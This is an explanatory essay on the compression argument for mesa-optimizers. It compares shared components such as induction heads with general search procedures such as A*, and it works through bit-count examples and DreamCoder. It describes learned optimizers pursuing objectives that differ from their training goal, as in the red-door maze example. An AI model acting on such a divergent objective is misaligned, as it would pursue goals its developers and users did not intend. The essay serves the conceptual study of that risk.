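# Shared components versus a single general procedure in the compression argument for mesa-optimizers

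## What is the compression argument for mesa-optimizers?

The compression argument in AI safety holds that training a neural network on a hard task may produce a network that searches for good actions, because training tends to produce simple solutions and a search procedure is a simple way to generate complicated behavior. Such a network has some criterion for its search, which may differ from the one its developers had in mind. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument in a few paragraphs, and forum writers have since restated and attacked it. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* summarizes it as the "compression argument for inner optimizers" and then objects to it, partly because of how much computation search requires.

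### Training, policies and transformers

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each setting of the weights gives a policy, which maps inputs to outputs or actions. Training starts from a random setting, measures how badly the network does on some examples (or how much reward it earns), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times. This procedure is usually called gradient descent. Developers choose the data, the score and the general design of the network, but nobody writes the algorithm that the finished network runs.

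So training in effect selects one policy from all those the network's design can express. Often many of these policies would do equally well on the training data, and the choice among them then depends on the training process's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favor some policies over others. The compression argument relies on one of these, a bias toward simplicity.

Today's language models are built on neural networks called transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At a given position, a head computes how relevant each earlier position is and brings in a mix of information from those positions, weighted by relevance. Each layer also contains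 an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small neural network of an older, simpler kind, which processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks add their results to the vector so that later layers can use them.

A forward pass is one run of a model from input to output. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. A language model produces a paragraph by making one forward pass for each token and adding that token to its input before the next pass.

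### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through settings of the weights. So does a planning program that predicts where various plans lead and picks the best one. Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), and it depends entirely on what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the person who went through possible designs until one held water. Similarly, an image classifier has very low error because training optimized it, and it generally does no optimizing itself.

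If training produces a network that does search, there are two optimizers. The training process is the base optimizer, and the score it optimizes is the base objective. The network is a mesa-optimizer (the paper glosses *mesa* as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*), and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, not to a small agent inside it. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that gave good results on the training data.

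The mesa-objective can differ from the objective the agent was trained on, and the paper gives a toy example. An agent learns to get through mazes in which every door happens to be red, and it earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On these mazes, the objective "reach something red" gives exactly the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent with that mesa-objective will navigate competently to the red objects. Safety researchers care whether a network searches because its skill may carry over to new situations while the goal its developers wanted does not.

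A network can also do well without search by using heuristics, which are rules that give good answers on some class of inputs without comparing alternatives. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so a network that learns them gains nothing from looking ahead. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many of the networks of 2019 were bundles of finely tuned heuristics. Developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which made it efficient to do the optimizing in advance. The paper offers theoretical considerations but no example of a learned mesa-optimizer. This is because Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, and because they thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer without a precise and general definition of the term.

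### The passage on compression

The argument needs a measure of simplicity, and the one it uses is description length: the number of bits needed to write a policy down in a fixed language. If the language is a programming language and |p| is the length of a program p in bits, then the description length of a policy π is

K(π) = min { |p| : program p computes π }.

Information theorists call this quantity Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros has a short description, since a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. K does not include running time, so a ten-line program counts as short even if it would run for a century.

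The paper's passage "Compression of complex policies" begins with tasks on which good performance takes a very complex policy. According to the passage, base optimizers are generally biased toward learned algorithms of lower complexity, for several reasons. Developers may penalize complexity directly through regularization, an extra term in the training score that typically penalizes large weights, or may build in constraints such as making different parts of the network share weights. Even without such a penalty, neural networks are more likely to fit a simple function to their data than a complicated one. A network also has limited capacity, so whatever it saves on one part of a policy leaves room to do better on another. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the same chapter by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, lists this limit as a form of simplicity bias in its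 own right. Other things being equal, the base optimizer will therefore tend toward a highly compressed policy.

Compressing a complex policy means exploiting some general feature of the task instead of storing the right output for every input. A mesa-optimizer does this by storing a way to generate options and a standard for ranking them. It can use these to find the policy, so its weights do not have to specify the policy in detail. If the network can also work out the important features of its surroundings when it encounters them, the policy can be compressed further because the network needs less prior information about those features.

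The paper illustrates this with a maze. The network receives a maze as input and must output a path from start to finish, and the training environment contains only one maze, a long and complicated one. One policy is to store the route turn by turn. If the route passes 10,000 forks, each a patternless choice between left and right, the stored version takes about 10,000 bits, and a route twice as long takes twice as many. The other policy is to store a general path-finding method. Breadth-first search, for example, spreads out from the start one step at a time until it reaches the exit and then traces its way back. It fits in some twenty lines of code, or a few thousand bits, and those lines do not get longer as the maze grows. (The figures here are only for scale; the paper gives none.)

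The solver can be short because it reads the maze's layout from its input, whereas the stored route needs the equivalent information in the weights. A base optimizer that selects for low description length might therefore arrive at a mesa-optimizer that can solve every maze, even though it trained on just one. The paper's other main reason to expect search is a small mathematical model in which more varied environments make search more worthwhile. Under the compression argument, however, search could appear with very little variety in the training data if the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough.

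"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that the effect should be strongest in tasks with widely varied details but common high-level features. Chess, Go and shogi, for example, have an enormous number of possible positions, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them. It looks ahead through sequences of moves and uses quick judgments to decide which sequences to explore. By contrast, a classifier trained on random noise can only memorize, because its labels follow no rule that would allow compression. The chess example is good evidence that search is a compact strategy for chess, but weaker evidence that training will find such a strategy unaided, because in the game-playing systems behind the example, people wrote the tree search by hand and training supplied only the heuristics.

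Short programs can be slow, and Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers while penalizing running time disfavors them. They think of mesa-optimization as delegation, in which the base optimizer leaves part of the work of optimizing to the network at run time. A penalty on running time discourages this delegation and favors working out useful heuristics during training and storing them in the network. They also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, about boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates without loops. It holds that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The intuition is probably that a program with a loop states a repeated step once, while a circuit needs new gates for every repetition. A transformer's forward pass also has a fixed depth, and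 whether the argument still holds given that limit is one of the disputes about compute.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" makes the compression argument with moderate confidence. A model that learns each output independently, as a table does, can never be a mesa-optimizer. A hypothetical base optimizer that looked for the shortest source code that solves a task would be much more likely to produce one. Real training lies somewhere between these extremes, and the paper calls it "less clear" how strongly selection favors mesa-optimizers there. The paper also lists an obstacle unrelated to length. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and a search algorithm may bring no improvement until a good part of it is in place, so training may never reach a short, effective policy even if one exists.

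### Wentworth's restatement

Three years later the alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing under the forum handle johnswentworth (2022), gave the argument a broader form in *What's General-Purpose Search*. He thought that many people who doubted the argument pictured search too narrowly. They imagined a system that generates complete candidate plans and throws out the bad ones, which he calls "babble and prune", and they concluded, correctly, that training was unlikely to produce anything so wasteful.

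He pointed out that people do not plan that way. Someone who needs groceries and has a full calendar first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be at that time, without listing entire trips to compare. Most of the work is noticing which constraint is tight and settling that one first. Similarly, a path-finding program in a maze can first try the directions that reduce its straight-line distance to the exit. It is solving an easier problem, the maze without its walls, and using the answer as a guide. On this account, general-purpose search is any process that takes in a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves or achieves it.

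According to johnswentworth, the key property of such a search process is that it is retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a different goal when given one. He expects training to favor this property because search is recursive. Solving a big problem usually means solving smaller ones, each with its own goal, and a system that can use the same search process for every subproblem has a much more compact encoding than one with a separate mechanism for each.

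His reason for expecting compactness differs somewhat from those in the 2019 paper. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to take any value, so the network carries out that policy across a larger region of parameter space, and training is more likely to land in a larger region. A toy calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If every parameter ranges over an interval of length 1, and a policy requires k of them to lie within a particular tenth of that interval, the policy occupies a fraction 10^(−k) of the space. A rival that needs ten more parameters occupies a region ten billion times smaller. Real networks are far less tidy, and commenters under the post disputed whether parameter counts work this way at all.

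He adds a need for generality to the need for compactness, because a system that meets many kinds of problems in training has to do well on all of them. He argues that a system under both pressures will, where possible, get its generality from "a smaller number of more general pieces" instead of a larger number of specialized ones. His three examples of such pieces are general-purpose heuristics, general-purpose generators of heuristics, and general-purpose search. He then quotes the compression passage from the 2019 paper and says that it makes basically this argument.

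In a forum comment from a debate that began that same month, he wrote that compactness makes "a whole boatload of case-specific heuristics" unlikely, since "lookup tables are not compact". He expected a subroutine for reasonably general planning that takes a goal from the rest of the system and returns a way to achieve it. He thought there might be a few such subroutines for different classes of problem, but guessed there would be "basically just one".

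### What the comparison leaves out

A piece of a network can be general because it performs one fixed operation that is useful in many tasks, or because it can solve any problem from a wide class. Looking up an earlier word in the text is general in the first sense, since it helps with translating, answering questions and continuing a list. The examples johnswentworth lists include both kinds. The straight-line rule for mazes works for any destination, but it does not plan by itself; it only guides where another process looks first. A preference for fewer, more general pieces could therefore lead to one planner that takes a goal as input, or equally to a library of shared components from which the network assembles a different specialist for each task, with no planner anywhere. Since such a library is not a lookup table either, the remark about lookup tables does not decide between these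 outcomes.

The maze example also doesn't show that compression favors search in particular. It compares a search algorithm only with a memorized route, and almost any method that uses the maze's structure will look short next to a memorized route. For example, an agent that always keeps one hand on the right-hand wall will get out of any maze whose walls are all connected and whose entrance and exit are on the outer edge. This rule is shorter than breadth-first search and, like it, doesn't get longer as the maze grows. But the agent compares no alternatives and represents no objective, so by the paper's definition it is not an optimizer. Wall-following fails on other mazes, and nothing so simple plays good chess, but it shows that a procedure can be shorter than memorization without searching. The contrast between chess and random noise has the same limitation. It separates tasks with structure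 from tasks without it, and a library of shared components also needs structure, so it would be just as useless on noise.

The 2019 passage calls a mesa-optimizer "an example" of a compressed policy, which leaves open that there are others and that some of them are shorter. Later versions of the argument tend to keep the two-way comparison. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing multi-agent AI systems, presents the preference for compact algorithms with internal search as the core mechanism behind mesa-optimization. It compares search with "direct policy encoding", which it says would take exponentially more parameters. The textbook-style *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model facing a wide variety of inputs may do better to search for an answer by planning than to memorize a good output for each situation. Neither compares search with a network whose specialists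 share most of their parts.

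## How does a shared component differ from a single general procedure?

A shared component does one fixed operation, while a general procedure can solve any problem from a wide class. Well-understood examples are the induction head, a small shared component that transformers learn in training, and A*, a general procedure for finding routes that researchers designed by hand in the 1960s.

### How an induction head works

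Text repeats itself, as when a name recurs or code refers back to the same variable. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. A network that can reuse earlier text will therefore predict the next token better.

Induction heads do this in the simplest way. If B followed A earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head makes the network more likely to predict B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that this takes two attention heads in different layers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence ABCAB, where C should come next if the pattern repeats:

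1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for C now also carries the information that B came just before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second B, with those records at every earlier position. The record at C matches, so most of the head's attention goes to C.
3. The head copies C into the vector at the current position, which raises the score of C as the next token.

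Strictly speaking, only the later head is the induction head. The two heads form a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that causes a behavior. The later head depends on the earlier head's output, which is why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, which also have MLP blocks.

The rule works whatever A and B are. To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens and then repeat it. Knowledge of the language doesn't help with random tokens, so a head that picks out the right token in the first half must be using the repetition. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on such sequences, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). They also saw the same heads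 take part in looser matching, where the earlier text only resembles the current text.

Researchers have since narrowed their view of what these heads do. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of information in its prompt without changing its weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Their evidence was causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, separated this measure from few-shot learning, in which a model solves a problem after seeing a few solved examples of the same task in its prompt. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters using ablation, which disables parts of a network to measure what depends on them.

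Few-shot learning depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens, except in the smaller models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models of up to 3 billion parameters. Two of these models got some of their depth by duplicating layers during training or by running the same layers twice. They relied on induction heads more than the ordinary model did for both kinds of learning.

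An induction head is thus a useful component with a limited job, and Godey and Artzi found that another mechanism can do much of that job. They gave 1.7-billion-parameter models a built-in output mechanism that can copy a token from anywhere in the context. On a short repeated sequence, the rest of the network showed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the modified models copied better.

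### How A* works

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, designed A* to find the lowest-cost path through a graph, a set of points joined by links that each have a cost. Their main example is a set of cities joined by roads. A* takes a start, one or more goals, a way to list any point's neighbors with the cost of reaching each, and a heuristic h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost from point n to the goal. For cities, h(n) can be the straight-line distance, since no road is shorter than that.

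A* gives every point it reaches a score,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n. The score estimates the total cost of a route that goes through n. The algorithm then repeats one step. It takes the waiting point with the lowest score, works out the scores of that point's neighbors, and adds them to the waiting points. For each neighbor it also notes which point the cheapest route came from. When the point with the lowest score is a goal, A* stops and follows these notes back to the start to recover the route.

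Suppose a driver can get from S to G through either A or B. The road from S to A is 4 km long and the road from S to B is 3 km. From A, G is 5 km away by road and 4 km in a straight line. From B, it is 9 km by road and 7 km in a straight line. So f(A) = 4 + 4 = 8 and f(B) = 3 + 7 = 10. A* extends the route through A, although B is nearer to the start, and reaches G in 9 km. No route through B can be shorter than 10 km, so A* returns S–A–G and never examines the road from B to G.

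Hart and colleagues proved that A* finds a shortest path if h, its estimate of the remaining distance, is never too high. Setting h to zero also meets this condition, but A* will then usually examine more points. They list routing telephone traffic, laying out printed circuit boards and proving theorems among the problems that amount to finding a path. Someone still has to put each problem into this form and supply a good estimate, so even A*, a standard example of a general algorithm, is general only over a certain class of problems.

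### Four tests

A* is retargetable because it receives its goal as an input. If the driver decides to go to a different town, the program and the map stay the same, and only the destination and the distances to it change. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 forum post written at the AI company Conjecture, argues that a general-purpose search algorithm must be retargetable, because a built-in target would limit it to one kind of problem. The target can be a location, as in A*, or a function that scores positions, as in Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible moves in a game.

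An induction head has no goal input. The current token determines which earlier position matches, but the head always copies the token after the match. To make it copy the token before the match, training would have to change the weights. Function-vector heads are harder to classify because the vector they carry affects which task the network performs. That vector might serve as the goal of a general procedure, or it might just select one of many routines already learned in training. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show that few-shot learning depends on these heads, but they don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

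A* also compares alternatives, keeping several unfinished routes and ranking them by their likely total cost. An induction head compares things too, in a sense, since it scores every earlier position for a match, and Olsson and colleagues write that these heads "search the context". But it ranks places to copy from by a fixed measure of similarity, not possible answers by how well they would achieve a goal. If ranking by similarity counted as optimization, every attention head would be an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition would cover all transformers. The more useful test is whether a system compares possible answers or plans against a goal.

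The third difference is the output. A* returns a complete route, while an induction head adds one contribution to the score of one token, which other parts of the network can strengthen or override. But this difference depends on the setting. A program that schedules deliveries might call A* thousands of times to get the distances between customers, and each route would then be an intermediate result. A general procedure can therefore be a shared component of a larger program.

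Both algorithms can handle new problems without being modified. An induction head can continue a new random sequence, and A* can find a path through a map that its designers never saw. A network can therefore do well on unfamiliar inputs without containing a general procedure. To test whether it contains one, experimenters have to change the goal as well as the input.

### Four designs

There are at least four ways to build a policy that handles many tasks. Suppose the tasks involve lists of numbers, such as finding the smallest number or finding the largest.

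1. Separate specialists: each task has its own routine, and the routines share nothing. The specialist for the smallest number and the specialist for the largest each contain their own code for sorting.
2. A fixed library: the policy has one copy of each component, such as "sort", "reverse", "drop the first item" and "take the first item". It also has a composition rule, which decides which components act on an input and in what order, and training fixes this rule. For the smallest number the rule is to sort and take the first item. For the largest it is to sort, reverse and take the first item.
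3. A searched library: the components are the same, but the policy works out how to combine them at run time. It receives a goal, tries different combinations and keeps one whose result meets the goal.
4. A single general procedure: one routine takes a description of any task in a wide class and produces the answer. To find the largest number, it receives a description such as "a member of the list that no other member exceeds" and returns a number that fits.

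The designs differ most clearly on a new task, such as finding the second-smallest number in a list with no repeats. The separate specialists need a new routine. The fixed library already has the right parts (sort, drop the first item, take the first item), but training has not provided that combination. The searched library can find it by trying combinations, and the general procedure needs only a description of the new task.

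Success on a new task still doesn't prove that a policy is searching, because training can fix a composition rule that depends on the input. For example, the rule might be to carry out whatever step the prompt names next. Given the prompt "sort, drop the first item, take the first item", a policy with a fixed library could then do a task it has never done before without comparing alternatives, because the prompt supplies the plan. A fairer test would state only the goal and leave the policy to find the steps.

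The line between a searched library and a single general procedure is not sharp either, because efficient search relies on stored parts. In the comments under Vendrov's post, Wentworth counts heuristics and saved answers to subproblems among the usual tricks of general-purpose search. A planner with a large stock of these looks much like a library whose parts are combined by search. The boundary between a fixed library and a searched one matters more for the compression argument, because a searched library always contains a process that takes a goal and compares ways to meet it, while a fixed library contains one only if one of its specialists searches within its own task.

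### The dispute over "search"

Whether a general procedure must also be a mesa-optimizer depends on what "search" means, and the two main participants in the forum debate used the word differently. Vendrov added a note to *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* in response to comments, defining search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. He considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. His central examples are A* and gradient descent, and his counterexample is a thermostat. Wentworth kept his broader meaning, which covers any process that takes a goal from a wide class and returns a plan, whether or not it tries out candidates.

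Wentworth and Vendrov agree about A* and gradient descent but disagree about people. Wentworth counts human planning as search. Vendrov observes that a person might directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, and he calls such reasoning "not very search-like".

Vendrov also brought up Gauss–Jordan elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, the method combines the equations to eliminate one unknown at a time. Subtracting the first from the second gives −2y = −4, so y = 2, and substituting this into the first gives x = 3. The same steps, repeated more times, solve a system with a thousand unknowns. The method never proposes or rejects candidate solutions, so Vendrov thought it would be "quite strange" to call it search. Yet it takes in a problem and returns a solution, so by his reading it fits Wentworth's description.

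Least squares shows that the same problem can have a solution of either kind. The task is to choose the numbers that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible, for instance when fitting a line to data. In the simplest case, the single number c that minimizes

(c − 2)² + (c − 4)² + (c − 9)²

is the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. One program can add the three numbers and divide by three. Another can run gradient descent on the same formula. If it starts at 0 and moves by a tenth of the slope each time, it goes through 3, 4.2 and 4.68 and gets ever closer to 5. The programs have the same objective and in the end give the same answer, but only the one that runs gradient descent moves through a series of candidates. By Vendrov's definition that program searches and the other does not. By Wentworth's definition it makes no difference how a program gets its answer.

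Another commenter objected that Wentworth's definition would even include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems. This rules out lookup tables, but it is unclear whether it also rules out Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves infinitely many problems that all have the same form. Whether linear equations are a wide enough class to meet the definition is a matter of degree.

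| Procedure | Does it evaluate many candidates? (Vendrov) | Does it take a goal from a wide class and return a plan? (Wentworth) |
|---|---|---|
| A* | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent on a given objective | Yes | Yes |
| A person planning a trip | Only a few | Yes |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination or the least-squares formula | No | Yes, if the class is wide enough |
| Thermostat | No | No, it accepts only a temperature |
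| Induction head | No, it only ranks earlier positions | No |

*Searching for Search* suggests a measure that narrows the disagreement. A process that finds one solution among 2^N candidates has done N bits of optimization, and one can ask where those bits came from. For example, 20 yes-or-no choices give about a million possible plans. Brute force gets all 20 bits by testing plans. If a good rule settles 15 of the choices in advance, 32 plans remain, and testing supplies only the last 5 bits. A formula such as the average leaves nothing to test. Vendrov similarly writes that an infinitely efficient search "is just optimal control", because it never considers a bad action. Real planners probably get some of their bits from rules and some from testing.

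The post adds that a search may consider candidates other than solutions. For example, a chess player might first go through the threats on the board, which any good plan has to deal with, and then think about moves. An experimenter who looks inside a network for complete candidate plans could miss this kind of search.

Wentworth holds that the arguments for mesa-optimization are about general problem-solving, so his meaning of "search" is the relevant one. He has a good case as far as compression goes, since Gauss–Jordan elimination is a short program that replaces an endless list of answers, and it is short because it is general, whether or not it compares alternatives. But the argument's conclusion is that a trained network is a mesa-optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of that term, which involves search through a space of possibilities, is closer to Vendrov's meaning. Showing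 that training favors general procedures in Wentworth's sense would still leave a further step to establish that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Since "general procedure" already names the wider notion, "search" can be reserved for comparing alternatives.

### Selection and control

Vendrov took his meaning of search from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the work on mesa-optimizers. A selection process can try any option in some space, get feedback on how good it is and then try another, and only its final output matters. A control process gets only one attempt, and each action affects what it can do next. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it flies only one path.

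Selection and control often combine. A chess program is a controller, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among many lines of play. Selection can also contain something like control. A clever search algorithm has to choose which option to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses time it cannot get back. In A*, the estimate h guides this choice.

Demski points out that the 2019 definition of an optimizer covers selection but leaves out control, and he doubts that this is right. A guided missile might predict where its target will be and steer by a formula. It would have a model of the world and an explicit objective but no mesa-objective, because it does not select among options. Powerful controllers might also go badly wrong, though not by explicitly planning to deceive anyone. A fixed library could be a controller of this kind if its components steer toward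 some outcome without comparing plans.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control precise and found none fully satisfying. One was that selection works offline, where only the end result matters, while control works online, where every step matters. But evolution is plainly selection, and it looks more like an online process. Demski ends the essay by suggesting that "selection" and "control" may be ways to analyze a system more than types of system.

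### Direct and amortized optimization

A distinction that Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* borrows from Bayesian statistics concerns when the optimizing happens. A direct optimizer does it at run time. For each input x, it looks for the output y that scores highest on some objective U:

y*(x) = argmax over y of U(x, y).

An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from inputs to solutions. In a simple version, training adjusts the parameters θ of a function f so that its outputs match known good solutions yᵢ for many inputs xᵢ:

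θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ error(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

At run time the system only has to compute f_θ*(x). The word "amortized" comes from finance, where it means spreading a cost over time. Here, the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses of the network.

A network trained on a million maps, each with a route that A* found, may learn to produce a good route for a new map without comparing alternatives. It will probably be fast, but nothing guarantees a good route on a map unlike those it trained on. A* is slower, but it finds a shortest route on any map, as long as it never overestimates the remaining distance.

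The terms "direct" and "amortized" describe how a system relates to its objective, not how the learned function f works inside. f could consist of separate specialists or a fixed library. It could also have learned to run its own search on each new map, in which case the amortized optimizer would contain a direct one, and training would have produced a mesa-optimizer.

It can be hard to tell from how well a system plays a game whether it searches. In the discussion of his post, Vendrov contrasted two DeepMind systems. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches through tens of thousands of positions before each move. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft at a very high level, very likely does no such search. He was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network, the part that suggests moves, when it plays without the tree search. He expected that it does not search, but because it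 was trained to imitate the results of a search, he thought it might fail in unfamiliar situations in ways similar to a system that does.

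## How much shorter does each kind of sharing make a policy?

A library shortens a policy by letting tasks share code. A general procedure can shorten it further because each task needs only a stated goal instead of instructions for reaching it. Adding up the bits in each of the four designs shows how much of the saving comes from search and how much shared parts would provide without it.

### The length of each design

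Suppose a policy has to handle K tasks. If each task has its own specialist, and specialist i takes sᵢ bits, the description length is

L(separate specialists) = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K.

A fixed library has one copy of each component, B bits in all. Each task then adds only its wiring, which is its part of the composition rule. If the wiring for task i takes wᵢ bits,

L(fixed library) = B + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K.

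A general procedure consists of a search routine of R bits and a model of the environment of M bits. The model predicts what each action leads to. (In A*, the list of neighboring points and road lengths does this.) Each task adds a specification of its goal, which takes gᵢ bits:

L(general procedure) = R + M + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K.

A searched library contains the components, the search routine and the goals. It also needs a model, unless its components can double as one. If they can,

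L(searched library) = B + R + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K.

Each total is an upper limit on the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, since some other program might compute the same policy in fewer bits. All four designs also need bits to recognize which task the policy is facing, and the totals leave these out.

### A worked example

Suppose each specialist takes 1,000 bits. The library takes 3,000 bits, plus 200 bits of wiring per task. The general procedure takes 8,000 bits (1,500 for the search routine and 6,500 for the model), plus 50 bits per goal. These numbers are made up for illustration.

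| Tasks | Separate specialists (1,000K) | Fixed library (3,000 + 200K) | General procedure (8,000 + 50K) | Searched library (4,500 + 50K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 8,050 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 8,200 | 4,700 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 8,500 | 5,000 |
| 34 | 34,000 | 9,800 | 9,700 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 23,000 | 13,000 | 9,500 |

For one task, sharing makes the policy longer. The fixed library becomes shorter than the specialists at 4 tasks, and the general procedure becomes shorter than the fixed library at 34 tasks.

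At 100 tasks, the general procedure saves 87,000 bits compared with the specialists. The fixed library saves 77,000 of those without any search. The library's share of the saving falls slowly as tasks are added, but never below 84%, because each further task saves 800 bits with the library and 950 with the general procedure. If we compare search only with memorization, we attribute all 87,000 bits to search, although it adds only 10,000 to what the library saves.

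The 10,000-bit difference could still determine which policy training selects. If training always selected the shortest policy, it would select the 13,000-bit policy over the 23,000-bit one, even though the difference is small compared with 100,000 bits. If a policy only has to be short enough to fit in the network, the library may do just as well.

The searched library has the same 3,000 bits of components as the fixed library and the same 1,500-bit search routine as the general procedure. It is as long as the fixed library at 10 tasks and shorter with more. A network that already has the library needs only 1,500 more bits to start searching, while a network starting from nothing needs 8,000, so in this example the library makes search worthwhile at 11 tasks instead of 34.

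This result depends heavily on the assumption that the components double as a model. Without it, the searched library takes 11,000 bits plus 50 per task, which is always longer than the general procedure and is shorter than the fixed library only when there are at least 54 tasks. The assumption is reasonable for a task like editing a list, because a system can run "sort" on a copy of the list and look at the result. It is less reasonable for a robot, because a component that produces the motor commands for grasping a cup does not predict whether the cup will slip.

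### What decides the outcome

If every task needs w bits of wiring or g bits of goal, the general procedure draws level with the fixed library at

K* = (R + M − B) / (w − g).

The break-even number of tasks is the extra fixed cost divided by the saving on each further task, which in the example is 5,000/150, or about 33. This number is sensitive to w. If better components cut the wiring to 100 bits per task, the two designs are equally long at 100 tasks. At 60 bits they are equally long at 500 tasks, and at 50 bits or fewer the general procedure is always longer. The size of the library therefore matters less than how much each new task adds to it.

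A policy may not have to store the wiring at all if it can compute it from the input. Information theorists have a measure for this, conditional complexity, which Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y:

K(x|y) = min { |p| : program p outputs x, given y }.

If x is the wiring for a task and y is the input, K(x|y) is the number of bits the policy still has to store. If a prompt lists the steps to carry out, the policy needs one rule for reading such lists, perhaps 500 bits long, and no wiring for individual tasks. The fixed library would then take 3,500 bits for any number of tasks. The general procedure could also avoid storing its 50 bits per task by reading goals from the input, but it would still take 8,000 bits.

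Often the input gives only the goal. The goal and the library may together determine the wiring, so that K(x|y) is small, but the shortest program that derives the wiring from them may be a search through combinations of components. The compression argument is strongest in this case. It is weaker if a simple rule connects goals to wiring, such as "if the question asks for the largest item, sort, reverse and take the first". A policy can store such rules instead of searching, but each rule takes up bits, and a varied set of goals may need many of them.

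### DreamCoder

Research on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, has put numbers on what a library saves. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns to write programs in some domain, such as list processing or drawing, while building a library of routines for it. DreamCoder looks for the library that minimizes an objective which *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) writes as

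L(Library) + Σᵢ L(Programᵢ | Library).

When programs are built from a fixed library of functions, a program's length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) defines that probability as the product of the probabilities of the functions in the program. Each function a program uses therefore lowers its probability and adds to its length, and common functions add less than rare ones. A function with probability 1/16 adds 4 bits, and one with probability 1/4 adds 2.

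DreamCoder works in cycles. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve its training tasks. In the first "sleep" phase, it rewrites those programs to expose their common parts, and adds a part to the library if this reduces the total length. In the second sleep phase, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a task's solution is likely to use, given the examples that define the task.

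In list processing, DreamCoder added about 20 routines, many of them built on earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest item, and then used that to find the nth largest item. It could then sort a list by taking the largest item, the second largest and so on. This program makes 5 function calls, compared with 32 when it is written out in the functions DreamCoder started with.

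The count of 5 calls leaves out the definitions of the routines, which would make up much of the total length if sorting were the only task. DreamCoder could spread their length over 109 training tasks. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) also reports that DreamCoder's programs for drawing patterns on a small grid were shorter on average with its library than without it. Program length correlated with the length of people's descriptions of the same patterns only when DreamCoder had the library.

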